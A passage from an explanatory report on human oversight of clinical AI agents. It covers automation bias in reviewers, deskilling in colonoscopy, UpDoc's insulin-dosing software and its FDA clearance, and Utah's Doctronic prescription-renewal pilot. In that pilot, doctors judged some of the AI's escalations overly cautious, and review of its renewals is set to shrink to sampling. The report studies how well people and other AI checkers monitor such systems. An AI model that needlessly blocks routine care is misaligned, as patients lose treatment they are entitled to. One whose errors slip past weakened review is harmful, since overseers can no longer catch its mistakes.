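One reason is that errors become rare as the software improves. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice on specialist consultations, notes that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept errors without detecting them. Suppose a new version of the agent makes half as many mistakes, 10 in 1,000 actions, but the reviewer has come to trust it and now catches only 20% of them. Eight errors still get through, the same number as before. The fall to 20% is invented, but the example shows how a better agent could leave patients no safer.

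Most experiments cannot measure this effect because they plant errors far more often than a usable product would make them. The doctors in Qazi's trial who received bad advice could have seen three mistakes in 75 minutes, which gave them some reason for suspicion. A reviewer who sees one wrong action in every 50 gets much less warning, so the trial may understate how often people miss rare errors.

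The time available for checking also matters. Qazi's doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient, while the reviewer in the example has half a minute per action. The trial did not vary the time available, so it cannot show how much haste adds to the problem. But checking an agent properly often means repeating part of its work. To check the potassium order, for example, a doctor would have to go through the chart again. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify independently.

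After one incident involving AI agents, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had so many long transcripts to review that it had to "heavily delegate" its analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents" (METR, 2026).

The effect of explanations is less clear. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with written radiology cases, found that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors. But *Cognitive reshaping* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations. One possible reason for the difference is that an explanation helps when it contains something the reader can check, and a doctor with little time may not check it.

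### Loss of practice

People may also become worse at a task because software does part of it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Some clinics use software that marks suspected growths on the screen. This software isn't an agent, but researchers can use it to compare how well doctors perform with and without help.

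Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared only examinations done without it, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

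The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI help may become less motivated and less focused without it.

But the study had no comparison centres that never received the software, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations in the study period, with and without AI, rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

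The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences like these. The researchers also had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends examining the colon while drawing the camera out. Doctors who worked more quickly could miss more adenomas without having lost any skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers both the missing withdrawal times and the likely remaining differences between the patients important limitations.

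Some of the drop may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates, 29.4% and 39.7%, had the largest declines.

Even with the software on, the later detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% doctors had achieved before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that loss of skill may have lowered the results of doctors working without AI in randomised trials, making AI look more useful than it is. A change in the patients or the pace of work seems at least as plausible an explanation for the lower rate, because it would reduce detection whether the software was on or off. The difference could also be due to chance.

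*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline over three years at one centre. The study analysed 4,712 matched examinations, half with the software and half without. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved even when they worked unaided, while those with low rates stayed about the same. This study was also observational, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed its results, pointed out that the team included developers of the software and that none of the doctors were beginners.

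A much larger American study included comparison sites, which the Polish study lacked. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 veterans' facilities after they received the software, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities without it. This is good evidence that the software helps while it is available, but it does not show how the doctors would perform if the software were taken away. An accompanying editorial warned that the software could hide a trainee's lack of skill until it was removed.

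It is still uncertain whether routine use of AI erodes the skills of experienced doctors. In a published response to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of practice need not be harmful, because doctors can turn their attention to other parts of the job. They think the loss becomes unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the automation is absent or misleading. They recommend scheduling periods of work with the AI switched off and auditing performance separately with and without it. Preserving skills is especially important with agents, because the person reviewing an agent's work needs much of the skill that the agent has taken over.

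### Whether better design helps

These experiments may test poor ways of reviewing, and a better arrangement could make people more effective. The simplest change is to review fewer actions more carefully. In the example, a random sample of 100 actions would contain about two of the 20 errors. The reviewer would catch about one, with a 29% chance of finding none. Random sampling can help estimate an agent's error rate over time, but it offers little protection to individual patients.

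A targeted sample could do better, depending largely on how well software can recognise risky actions. Suppose the software selects the 200 actions it rates riskiest, and these contain 16 of the 20 errors. If the reviewer catches 80% of those errors because she has more time for each action, she finds about 13. That is slightly more than the 12 she finds by reading everything, and she reads only a fifth as many actions. But if the sample contains only 8 of the 20 errors, she finds about 6.

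The strongest evidence that a hospital can safely reduce human review comes from breast screening. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two people. The AI-supported arm detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds, many of which screening may have missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so the lighter workload did not appear to increase missed cancers. This is much better evidence than an agreement rate, but it concerns one narrow, repeated task, unlike the varied work of an agent.

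Another proposal is to make reviewers form their own judgement before they see the AI system's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia's biomedical informatics department of its research, reports that physicians deferred to the AI system more when they saw its suggestion first. This supports the proposal, but the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, and many still gave up a correct answer when the citations looked convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved diagnosis whether it served as a first or a second opinion.

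In that trial, working with the AI system was not clearly better than using the system alone. The gap was wider in an earlier experiment that Sánchez describes: doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. A human reviewer can therefore make results worse by rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice. Both studies tested diagnosis, though, so they provide little evidence about whether a doctor would stop a dangerous order.

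Independent judgement also takes a lot of work, because a reviewer who decides on the right action before looking at the agent's has done much of the agent's job. Doing this for 1,000 routine actions would remove most of the reason for having an agent, so it makes more sense for the few actions whose consequences would be serious.

Showing the reviewer how uncertain the advice is could take much less effort. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. This time all 72 doctors, who again had AI training, could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six written cases, three of which came with deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating shown as a traffic light and a number. Each rating was the average from three language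 models of different families.

The doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is direct evidence that design can help, although the true benefit could be small. Because the doctors received both signals together, the trial cannot show which one made the difference. The traffic light also depends on other models detecting the mistake, and language models often miss the same errors, so a green light could appear beside a wrong recommendation and mislead doctors as much as a convincing citation could.

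Some companies use the agent's own confidence for a similar purpose. *As the dream of the autonomous clinical trial dawns* (Buntz, 2026) describes software from eClinical Solutions that converts trial data into a standard format and displays its confidence in each conversion, so that reviewers can decide how much time to spend checking it. This is efficient if the confidence is well founded. In CliniCARE-Bench, however, most systems were confident about the patient with fluid in the abdomen, although the record did not contain enough information to settle the question. A reviewer who trusted that confidence would have spent too little time on a case that needed careful checking.

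### Staff who answer for the agent's actions

Reviewing an agent's work also creates work and worry for the reviewers. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 doctors and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The participants hoped that agents would take over paperwork and coordination, but many expected to spend some of the time saved on checking the agents' work. "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," one nurse said. The researchers call this second-order workload, the work of supervising a system that does the original task.

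Another nurse thought it would be hard to stop thinking about work after a shift, because the agent would still be running and might need someone to intervene. The same nurse also raised the problem of rare errors, saying that people might stop questioning the system "because it usually works".

The participants also expected to remain responsible for actions they had not taken. One doctor said they could not tell a patient that the AI had done it. A nurse said that patients harmed by an agent would come to the staff, who would have to deal with the consequences of a decision they had not made.

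These are mostly expectations, since few participants had experience with such agents, and the researchers gave everyone a definition of agentic AI before the interview. The study therefore cannot show whether agents increase workload or stress. The worry about responsibility is still reasonable, because the reviewer in the worked example spends a full working day checking, catches most of the errors, and may still be held responsible for the eight she missed. Mache and colleagues argue that staff cannot reasonably take full responsibility for actions they cannot adequately observe, understand, interrupt or reconstruct. They want hospitals to settle who is responsible for choosing, configuring and monitoring the system separately from who is responsible for decisions about individual patients.

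## Insulin dosing at home by software

A doctor who has no time to check every dose can approve a dosing rule in advance and let software apply it. Some companies sell software that does this for insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Patients use it at home, so no nurse is there to question an odd instruction.

### Why insulin suits software, and why it is dangerous

People with type 2 diabetes respond poorly to their own insulin, and many eventually need injections. The simplest treatment is one daily injection of long-acting (basal) insulin. The right dose varies a lot between people, so the usual method, called titration, is to start low and adjust in small steps.

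Titration is an unusually good task for software. Patients measure their blood sugar every morning before eating, so a reading soon shows whether each dose was about right. In the potassium example, an agent could fail to order the retest, but here the retest is part of the patient's routine. Professional societies also publish rules for turning readings into doses.

Nearly a quarter of the 33 million American adults with type 2 diabetes have poor blood sugar control, according to *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023). Doctors typically adjust insulin at clinic visits, which are three to six months apart. Without the software, patients would therefore often stay on the same dose for months rather than have a specialist review it every few days.

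The danger is hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, from too much insulin. It can make a person shaky and confused, and in severe cases cause seizures, unconsciousness or death. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) treats a level below 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L) as clinically significant, and an episode as severe if the level falls below 40 mg/dL or the patient needs another person's help.

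High blood sugar does most of its damage over years, while a large insulin overdose can kill within hours. Sensible dosing rules therefore raise the dose slowly and lower it quickly. Nobody can remove insulin once it is injected, and a long-acting insulin keeps working for about a day, including while the patient is asleep.

### The Stanford trial

Nayak and colleagues tested voice-guided titration at four Stanford primary care clinics between March 2021 and December 2022 (trial number NCT05081011). They screened 330 people and randomised 39, of whom 32 completed enrolment. All had type 2 diabetes and needed to start or adjust a once-daily insulin.

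Sixteen of the patients received an Amazon smart speaker running the researchers' software. A clinician first chose each patient's starting dose, target range and titration instructions. Every day, in a conversation of about two minutes, the patient told the speaker their latest blood sugar reading and how much insulin they had taken, and the speaker replied with a dose. The AI handled only the conversation, and the doses came from fixed rules based on published guidelines.

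The other 16 had their insulin adjusted by their clinicians as usual. They also got a speaker, which reminded them to fill in an online log. The trial lasted eight weeks.

| Result over eight weeks | Voice software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Average dose adjustments per patient | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Average adherence to insulin, from patients' logs | 82.9% | 50.2% |
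| Patients with blood sugar under control | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average change in fasting blood sugar | −45.9 mg/dL | +23.0 mg/dL |
| Episodes of non-severe low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |
| Episodes of severe low blood sugar | 0 | 0 |

A dose counted as optimal once the patient's three-day average reached the goal. Fewer than half of the usual-care group reached an optimal dose within 56 days, so that group has no median time. Healio's *Voice-based AI app reduces time to optimal basal insulin dose* (2023) gives the median as 56 days, which makes usual care look faster than it was.

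The benefit probably came from adjusting doses more often. Sharif Vakili, one of the trial's lead researchers, later said in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that the software group had received about five times as much care and that its better outcomes were "not particularly mysterious." The trial had no group whose doses a nurse or pharmacist adjusted every few days, and none that used the same rules through an ordinary app. It is therefore much stronger evidence for frequent, rule-based dose adjustment than for voice or AI.

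The adherence figures are weaker than they look, because a patient who took the insulin but didn't log it would appear to have missed the dose. The blood sugar results are more convincing, though most of those readings were also self-reported. Part of the gap between the groups arose because the usual-care group got worse, so the results may overstate the software's advantage over better ordinary care.

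The software reduced the dose in response to all 11 episodes of low blood sugar, and no clinician had to intervene. This is reassuring about mild episodes, which are common. None of the 16 participants had a severe episode, but that result is statistically compatible with a true risk as high as 17% over eight weeks, so the trial provides very little evidence about these rare episodes.

The patients had little supervision. Eleven of the 16 had no contact with the research team after enrolment, although clinicians changed the plans of four patients, mostly to alter the target range or the maximum dose. Stanford's own account, *'Smart speaker' shows potential for better self-management of Type 2 diabetes* (Flynn, 2024), reports that patients using the software needed far fewer appointments, but in the published results both groups averaged 1.3 diabetes visits.

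Vakili and Ashwin Nayak later founded UpDoc, which sells software for the same kind of care. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that the trial used a research system that "wasn't UpDoc at that time". News coverage has tended not to distinguish clearly between that system and UpDoc's product. For example, DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) cites the trial as evidence for "the technology", while noting that the company did not exist until three months after the trial ended.

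### One glucose reading in UpDoc

The FDA cleared UpDoc for adults with type 2 diabetes on 23 December 2025 (K253281). Six months later, UpDoc (2026) announced what it called the first clearance of a software medical device that uses "patient-facing large language models". In an analysis published that day, *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), the regulatory consultancy Innolitics could not rule out that the company meant a newer clearance. The law firm Steptoe, in *The Weekly Inference*, takes the announcement to mean the December one.

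The clearance letter and attached summary (FDA, 2025) describe a web portal for the clinician, a phone app for the patient, and a cloud application with two parts. The "Conversation Service", also called the UpDoc Agent, talks or chats with the patient. The "Clinical Service" works out the insulin instructions from the clinician's settings.

Suppose a doctor starts a patient on 20 units of a long-acting insulin, with a maximum of 40 and a fasting target of 80 to 130 mg/dL. The doctor's rule is to add 2 units if the last three fasting readings average more than 130, but at most once every three days. These settings are invented, though UpDoc would allow them.

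One morning the patient tells the app that her reading is 162, that she took her 20 units last night and that she feels fine. The conversation software has to turn this into separate entries: a fasting reading of 162, a dose of 20 units and no symptoms. The dosing software then takes over. The two earlier readings were 150 and 144, so the average is

(162 + 150 + 144) / 3 = 152,

which is above 130. If the last increase was at least three days ago, the new dose is 22 units. That is a rise of 10%, within UpDoc's default limit of 20% per change and well under the doctor's maximum. The app tells the patient to take 22 units until the next adjustment, and the doctor can see the reading and the new dose in the portal.

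If the reading is 62 instead, the software can lower the dose the same day rather than waiting three days, and tell the patient to eat something sweet, as the doctor's plan provides. Repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells her to seek medical attention. Fixed rules determine when both kinds of escalation happen.

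Suppose the patient says 62 and the conversation software records 162. The dosing software applies the rule correctly and raises the dose by two units, to 22, for someone whose blood sugar is already low. The extra insulin may matter less than the missing advice to eat. Innolitics identifies this kind of error as the main remaining risk of the language model. The model can't invent a dose, but it can extract the wrong facts or route them incorrectly.

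It is a problem that the risk ends up here, because misreported values were the fault AI judges missed most often in Ghafouri's experiment. A patient can avoid the problem for blood sugar by connecting a meter or sensor that sends the number directly. But these devices can't detect whether she took last night's insulin or felt dizzy this morning, so that information still depends on what she says and how the software records it.

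The 20% limit also protects less than it seems to, because it applies to each change separately. With an increase every three days, seven increases in three weeks could in principle take a dose of 20 units to

20 × 1.2⁷ ≈ 72 units.

An older device called d-Nav, which the FDA used as the comparison for UpDoc, allows an increase at most once a week, so the same arithmetic gives about 35 units. Low readings should stop such increases long before the dose gets that high, if the system records them correctly. If it doesn't, the most useful safeguard is the maximum dose, which would limit the patient in the example to 40 units regardless of the recorded readings.

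### Keeping the conversation apart from the dose

UpDoc sets doses with a fixed rule, which makes the most dangerous part of the system the easiest to test. The rule always gives the same dose for the same entries, so engineers can run it on thousands of combinations, including ones that no patient has yet produced. If the language model's supplier releases a new version, the app may phrase its questions differently or misinterpret different patients' answers, but the dosing rule will not change.

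The dosing half of the design has a precedent in Glucommander, insulin software for hospitals. The FDA describes it as a "deterministic, rule-based algorithm" that applies safety limits to each calculation and prompts clinicians to review extreme readings. UpDoc mainly adds the conversation, which matters for people who struggle with apps or arithmetic.

Because the dosing rule is separate from the language model, it can use only the information it was designed to use. UpDoc takes account of blood sugar, insulin taken, meals and symptoms. A patient might mention that she has just started steroid tablets, which raise blood sugar, or that she must fast tomorrow for a medical procedure. A good nurse would see at once that the usual rule no longer fits. A language model might also detect the problem, but it doesn't set the dose, so the remark is useful only if the system passes it to a clinician.

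UpDoc's locking whenever a patient reports an unexpected symptom is a cautious response to this problem, but it could be a nuisance if a sore throat is enough to stop the software. Data on how often UpDoc locks, and how often it does so for good reason, would help show whether it saves clinicians' time.

### What the FDA had to go on

UpDoc reached the market through a 510(k), the American procedure in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable", and the company wrote in its own summary that "No clinical testing was performed."

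The evidence consisted of software and cybersecurity testing, an analysis of what could go wrong, and usability studies in which patients and clinicians tried the critical tasks. The FDA concluded from these studies that both groups could use the device without errors that would compromise safety. The summary omits the number of participants and how often the software misrecorded a spoken value.

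The rest of the case was UpDoc's similarity to d-Nav, which has some clinical evidence behind it. Ying and colleagues cite a study in which health professionals with d-Nav achieved better blood sugar control than professionals alone. *A scalable application of artificial intelligence-driven insulin titration program* reports on the first 600 patients at a centre that used d-Nav with dedicated clinical support. Both groups of d-Nav patients had professional help as well as the software. They also entered readings by keypad or from a meter, while UpDoc accepts speech and chat and may raise doses more often.

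Clearance without a trial is normal for a 510(k), and it's defensible here if UpDoc is seen as a dose calculator, which is how the FDA classified it, under a regulation originally meant for lung-function calculators. The case is weaker for the conversation software that makes UpDoc different. Neither FDA document mentions a language model. Innolitics notes that press reports in 2024 named several, including GPT-4, but the public record contains no model version or test of the conversation software.

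The clearance also includes a plan for future changes that UpDoc can make without a new application. The company may, for instance, raise the maximum dose that clinicians can configure, redefine symptoms or add Spanish and Mandarin. Every change must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic" and pass all the automated tests, and data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. The plan sets these strict conditions for the dose but doesn't mention replacing the language model, the change most likely to alter how the system interprets what patients tell it.

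### How agentic is it?

In its June 2026 announcement, UpDoc called its product the "first FDA-cleared agentic clinical AI platform" and described clinicians deploying agents to complete tasks "autonomously on their behalf". Its example was an agent that detects a patient's blood sugar drifting, adjusts the insulin, triggers a follow-up test and documents everything in the health record. The December clearance covers only instructions for insulin treatment.

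The American health research agency ARPA-H defines agentic AI as systems that can "act independently to achieve pre-determined goals with minimal human oversight". UpDoc arguably meets this definition because it changes doses without asking anyone, but the definition is broad enough that a thermostat arguably meets it too. Like the script that orders potassium, UpDoc takes consequential actions with very little freedom in choosing them. Its treatment decisions follow a script, though the language model may have some freedom in how it conducts the conversation.

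When ARPA-H announced the teams for its four-year heart disease programme, it said the goal was to create the "world's first, reliable, FDA-authorized clinical agentic AI system", which suggests the agency thinks none exists yet. UpDoc, one of the companies it is backing, announced in September 2026 that the agency had selected it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system (UpDoc, 2026).

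Vakili describes the agent more modestly than the marketing does. He told Healthcare Innovation that it adjusts the dose because "I've permitted it to do that ahead of time", and that it cannot go beyond what he has authorised for that patient. He approves a plan in advance rather than each dose, with a later audit through the portal. A doctor also prescribes the insulin, whereas in Utah's pilot AI renews prescriptions. Physicians are still double-checking the system during its first deployments, at health systems that include Cleveland Clinic and UCSF Health.

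Approving a plan is a much better use of a doctor's attention than approving a hundred small changes, as long as the plan suits the patient and somebody revisits it. A doctor who accepted the default settings for every patient would be providing very little oversight.

The FDA does not always require a doctor to set dosing limits. In September 2026 it cleared MODI, an app from the Israeli company DreaMed that uses readings from a continuous glucose sensor to adjust injected insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes. *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that clinicians do not have to set dosing parameters at the start or approve each change. A doctor still has to prescribe MODI, but the company's algorithm produces the dosing plan.

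### Software that learns how to dose

Ying and colleagues tested a bolder approach, but in hospitals, where patients are much safer than at home. Their system had learned from hospital records how to recommend insulin doses, rather than following a rule chosen by a doctor. Between October 2021 and September 2022, they randomly assigned 149 adults with type 2 diabetes in three Chinese hospitals to five days of insulin dosing guided by either the system or senior physicians with more than ten years' experience.

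A sensor measured the share of time each patient's blood sugar stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The average was 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with the physicians, a difference of 2.7 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). This met the researchers' preset standard for judging the system no worse than the physicians, which required ruling out a shortfall of 6 points, or about 86 minutes a day. The trial does not show that the system was better. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

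However, doctors reviewed the system's recommendations every morning before patients received the doses, and adopted 752 of 760. Like other agreement rates, this does not show whether the review was needed, because the eight exceptions may have been dangerous doses or good ones. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports an earlier trial of learned dosing with 16 hospital patients, in which doctors adopted 90.2% of recommendations. The rate may have been higher in the later trial because the software was better, the doctors were more trusting or the patients were different.

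The task was also easier than it would be at home because the patients ate standard meals, staff were on hand, and the researchers excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease. The result is good evidence for letting the system draft doses on a specialist ward, but weak evidence for removing the morning review and even weaker evidence for using the system at home.

Software that learns from data does not necessarily give better doses. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, describes a comparison by Unsworth and colleagues of two calculators for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. Only one calculator adapted to the user over time. It did no better than the other at keeping blood sugar in range during the day, and users accepted only 78.7%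 of its mealtime doses, compared with 93.5% of the other's. The analysis included 33 people, too few to show whether the adaptive calculator's advice was no better or people just didn't follow it.

Automated insulin pumps go furthest in acting without human approval. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and the pump raises, lowers or pauses the flow of insulin within programmed limits, without asking the user or a doctor. Engineers first designed these systems for type 1 diabetes. Ying and colleagues note that trials have since shown benefits in type 2 as well, although cost and complexity put some patients off. The pumps are becoming ordinary products. *FDA Clears Twiist Insulin Pump for Type 2* (Yesil, 2026) reports one clearance in October 2026, and Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes growing competition among tubeless pumps that stick to the skin.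 Pumps can safely adjust doses without approval largely because each adjustment is tiny and the next reading arrives within minutes. They also use fast-acting insulin, so a pump that detects falling blood sugar can often prevent a severe episode by pausing, whereas someone who has injected a day's worth of long-acting insulin can only eat sugar and keep checking.

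## Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

In Utah, a company called Doctronic is testing an AI system that decides whether a patient should go on taking a medicine that a clinician once prescribed. The job is less mechanical than that of UpDoc's software, which applies a dosing rule that a doctor has approved for each patient. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. In its news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in such decisions. According to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, the system had been live since December.

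The plan is to withdraw doctors' review in stages. In the latest detailed accounts, from the summer of 2026, a doctor still approved every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. The pilot has therefore produced data on how often doctors agree with the AI, but not on what happens when the AI acts alone.

### The waiver and the drug list

American states license the people who may prescribe medicines, and software cannot hold a licence. A 2024 Utah law, however, lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relax particular rules for one company for a limited time. The agency that regulates the field must agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

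The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) took effect when the parties signed it in October 2025, despite being titled a draft. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. During that time, the licensing division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises a renewal. A clinician working for Doctronic can still be the named prescriber, and the division agrees not to discipline that clinician solely for being named. All other laws still apply, patients can still sue, and either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time.

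The AI may renew only the 192 drugs on an attached list. Most are common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, but the list also includes contraceptives and a few vitamins. The AI office states in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

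The last exclusion is less strict than its wording suggests. The list includes metformin, for diabetes, and levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, although thyroid tests and, for metformin, kidney tests could inform a renewal, according to the same memorandum. It also includes furosemide, a diuretic that can cause low potassium.

### How a renewal works

Suppose a woman is about to run out of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. She opens a free account, proves her identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the bottle. The AI reads the label, checks that the name matches hers and looks her up in Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the AI must refer the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

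Otherwise the AI interviews her. It confirms what she takes and why, asks whether the drug is working and whether she has noticed side effects, checks her other medicines and allergies, and asks about new illnesses and blood tests. It then applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates. It cannot change the dose or start a new drug. The woman or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system. The AI can take very few actions, but choosing between them requires more judgement than UpDoc's arithmetic.

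Its main weakness is missing information. Surescripts shows that a pharmacy supplied a drug, but not the patient's test results, blood pressure readings or hospital notes. The AI office acknowledges that a doctor may have stopped a drug while the prescription still looks active in the pharmacy data. If a hospital took the woman off lisinopril last month because her blood pressure had fallen too low, that change may reach the AI only if she mentions it. A doctor reviewing the same information would miss it too.

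### Three phases

The agreement reduces doctors' review as the number of patients grows.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase one, doctors approve renewals before they are issued, and in the other two phases they audit them afterward. Auditing is more useful here than it would be for insulin, because a doctor who spots a mistake a few days into a 90-day supply can often phone the patient before the mistake does much harm.

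Press accounts of these thresholds differ from the agreement. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would total 2,250 across the list's nine classes. The agreement requires only 250 patients in total, across 192 drugs, so doctors may see only a handful of cases involving blood thinners and none for some other drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of all of them.

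The agreement lists the measures that matter in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it does not set a score the system must reach. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, a company whose AI renews some psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of its first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

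In phase three, a language model would still check every conversation, and for at least 90% of renewals this would be the only routine review. Ghafouri found that language models used as checkers often miss misreported values. They also cannot detect an illness that the patient never mentioned.

Doctronic plans to update the system regularly and use clinical outcomes in its training. The agreement does not require a changed system to return to phase one, so the version that runs with the least review could differ considerably from the one doctors checked.

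### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the rest overly cautious. These rates give the following totals per 1,000 requests.

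| AI's decision | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

The 65 disputed renewals come from

0.72 × 0.09 = 0.0648.

If doctors stopped reviewing renewals and nothing else changed, then out of every 1,000 requests, the AI would issue about 65 renewals that a doctor would have held up. The sampling in phase three would catch between three and six of these, after the AI had issued them.

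Doctors would have much less to do, since they would handle only the 280 escalated requests and review 36 to 72 of the renewals, roughly a third of all cases. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates unnecessarily. This would save more work, but it could also increase the number of disputed renewals, depending on how well the system distinguishes unnecessary escalations from necessary ones.

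Some accounts also give a figure of 97%, the share of cases in which at least one of two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate. This is easy to mistake for a higher agreement rate, but it includes cases that a second doctor reviewed because the first had not approved the renewal. The second doctor agreed with the AI in about six of every nine such cases. Neither doctor approved the other 3% of recommendations, or about 22 per 1,000 requests.

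This way of counting favours the AI, because the second doctors apparently looked only at cases where the first had objected. They might have objected to some of the renewals that the first doctors approved. The 97% is also lower than it would be if the first doctors' objections were random. In that case a second doctor would approve 91% of the disputed renewals too, and the combined figure would be

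1 − 0.09² ≈ 99.2%.

The gap suggests that many of the disputed cases were more doubtful than the rest, and that the first doctors were not just being inconsistent.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so they were judging their employer's product. That conflict of interest and automation bias could both have raised their agreement rate. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. Because the pilot was still in phase one, the figures probably cover no more than about 250 patients, some of whom renewed several drugs. If there were 250 requests, doctors disputed about 16 of 180 recommendations, and the true agreement rate, allowing only for chance, could be anywhere from about 87% to 95%.

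In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If so, even a competent doctor might fail Legion's 98% standard. But agreement between doctors is hard to measure without second opinions on the undisputed cases too.

### Disagreement and harm

A disputed renewal is not necessarily dangerous. If the doctor wanted a recent kidney test, the result might well have been normal. Some of the drugs on the list, such as allergy tablets, are unlikely to do much harm in another 30 days. Refusing a renewal can also hurt a patient, for instance one who goes without blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment. To estimate harm from the 65 disputed renewals, researchers would need to know how many involved a real problem and how many of those problems would have injured the patient.

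Doctronic has rated the disagreements using a published scale of medical risk. After about three months, the AI office reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that none exceeded "minor-to-moderate risk". This is mildly reassuring, though the company did the rating itself and covered only cases where somebody objected.

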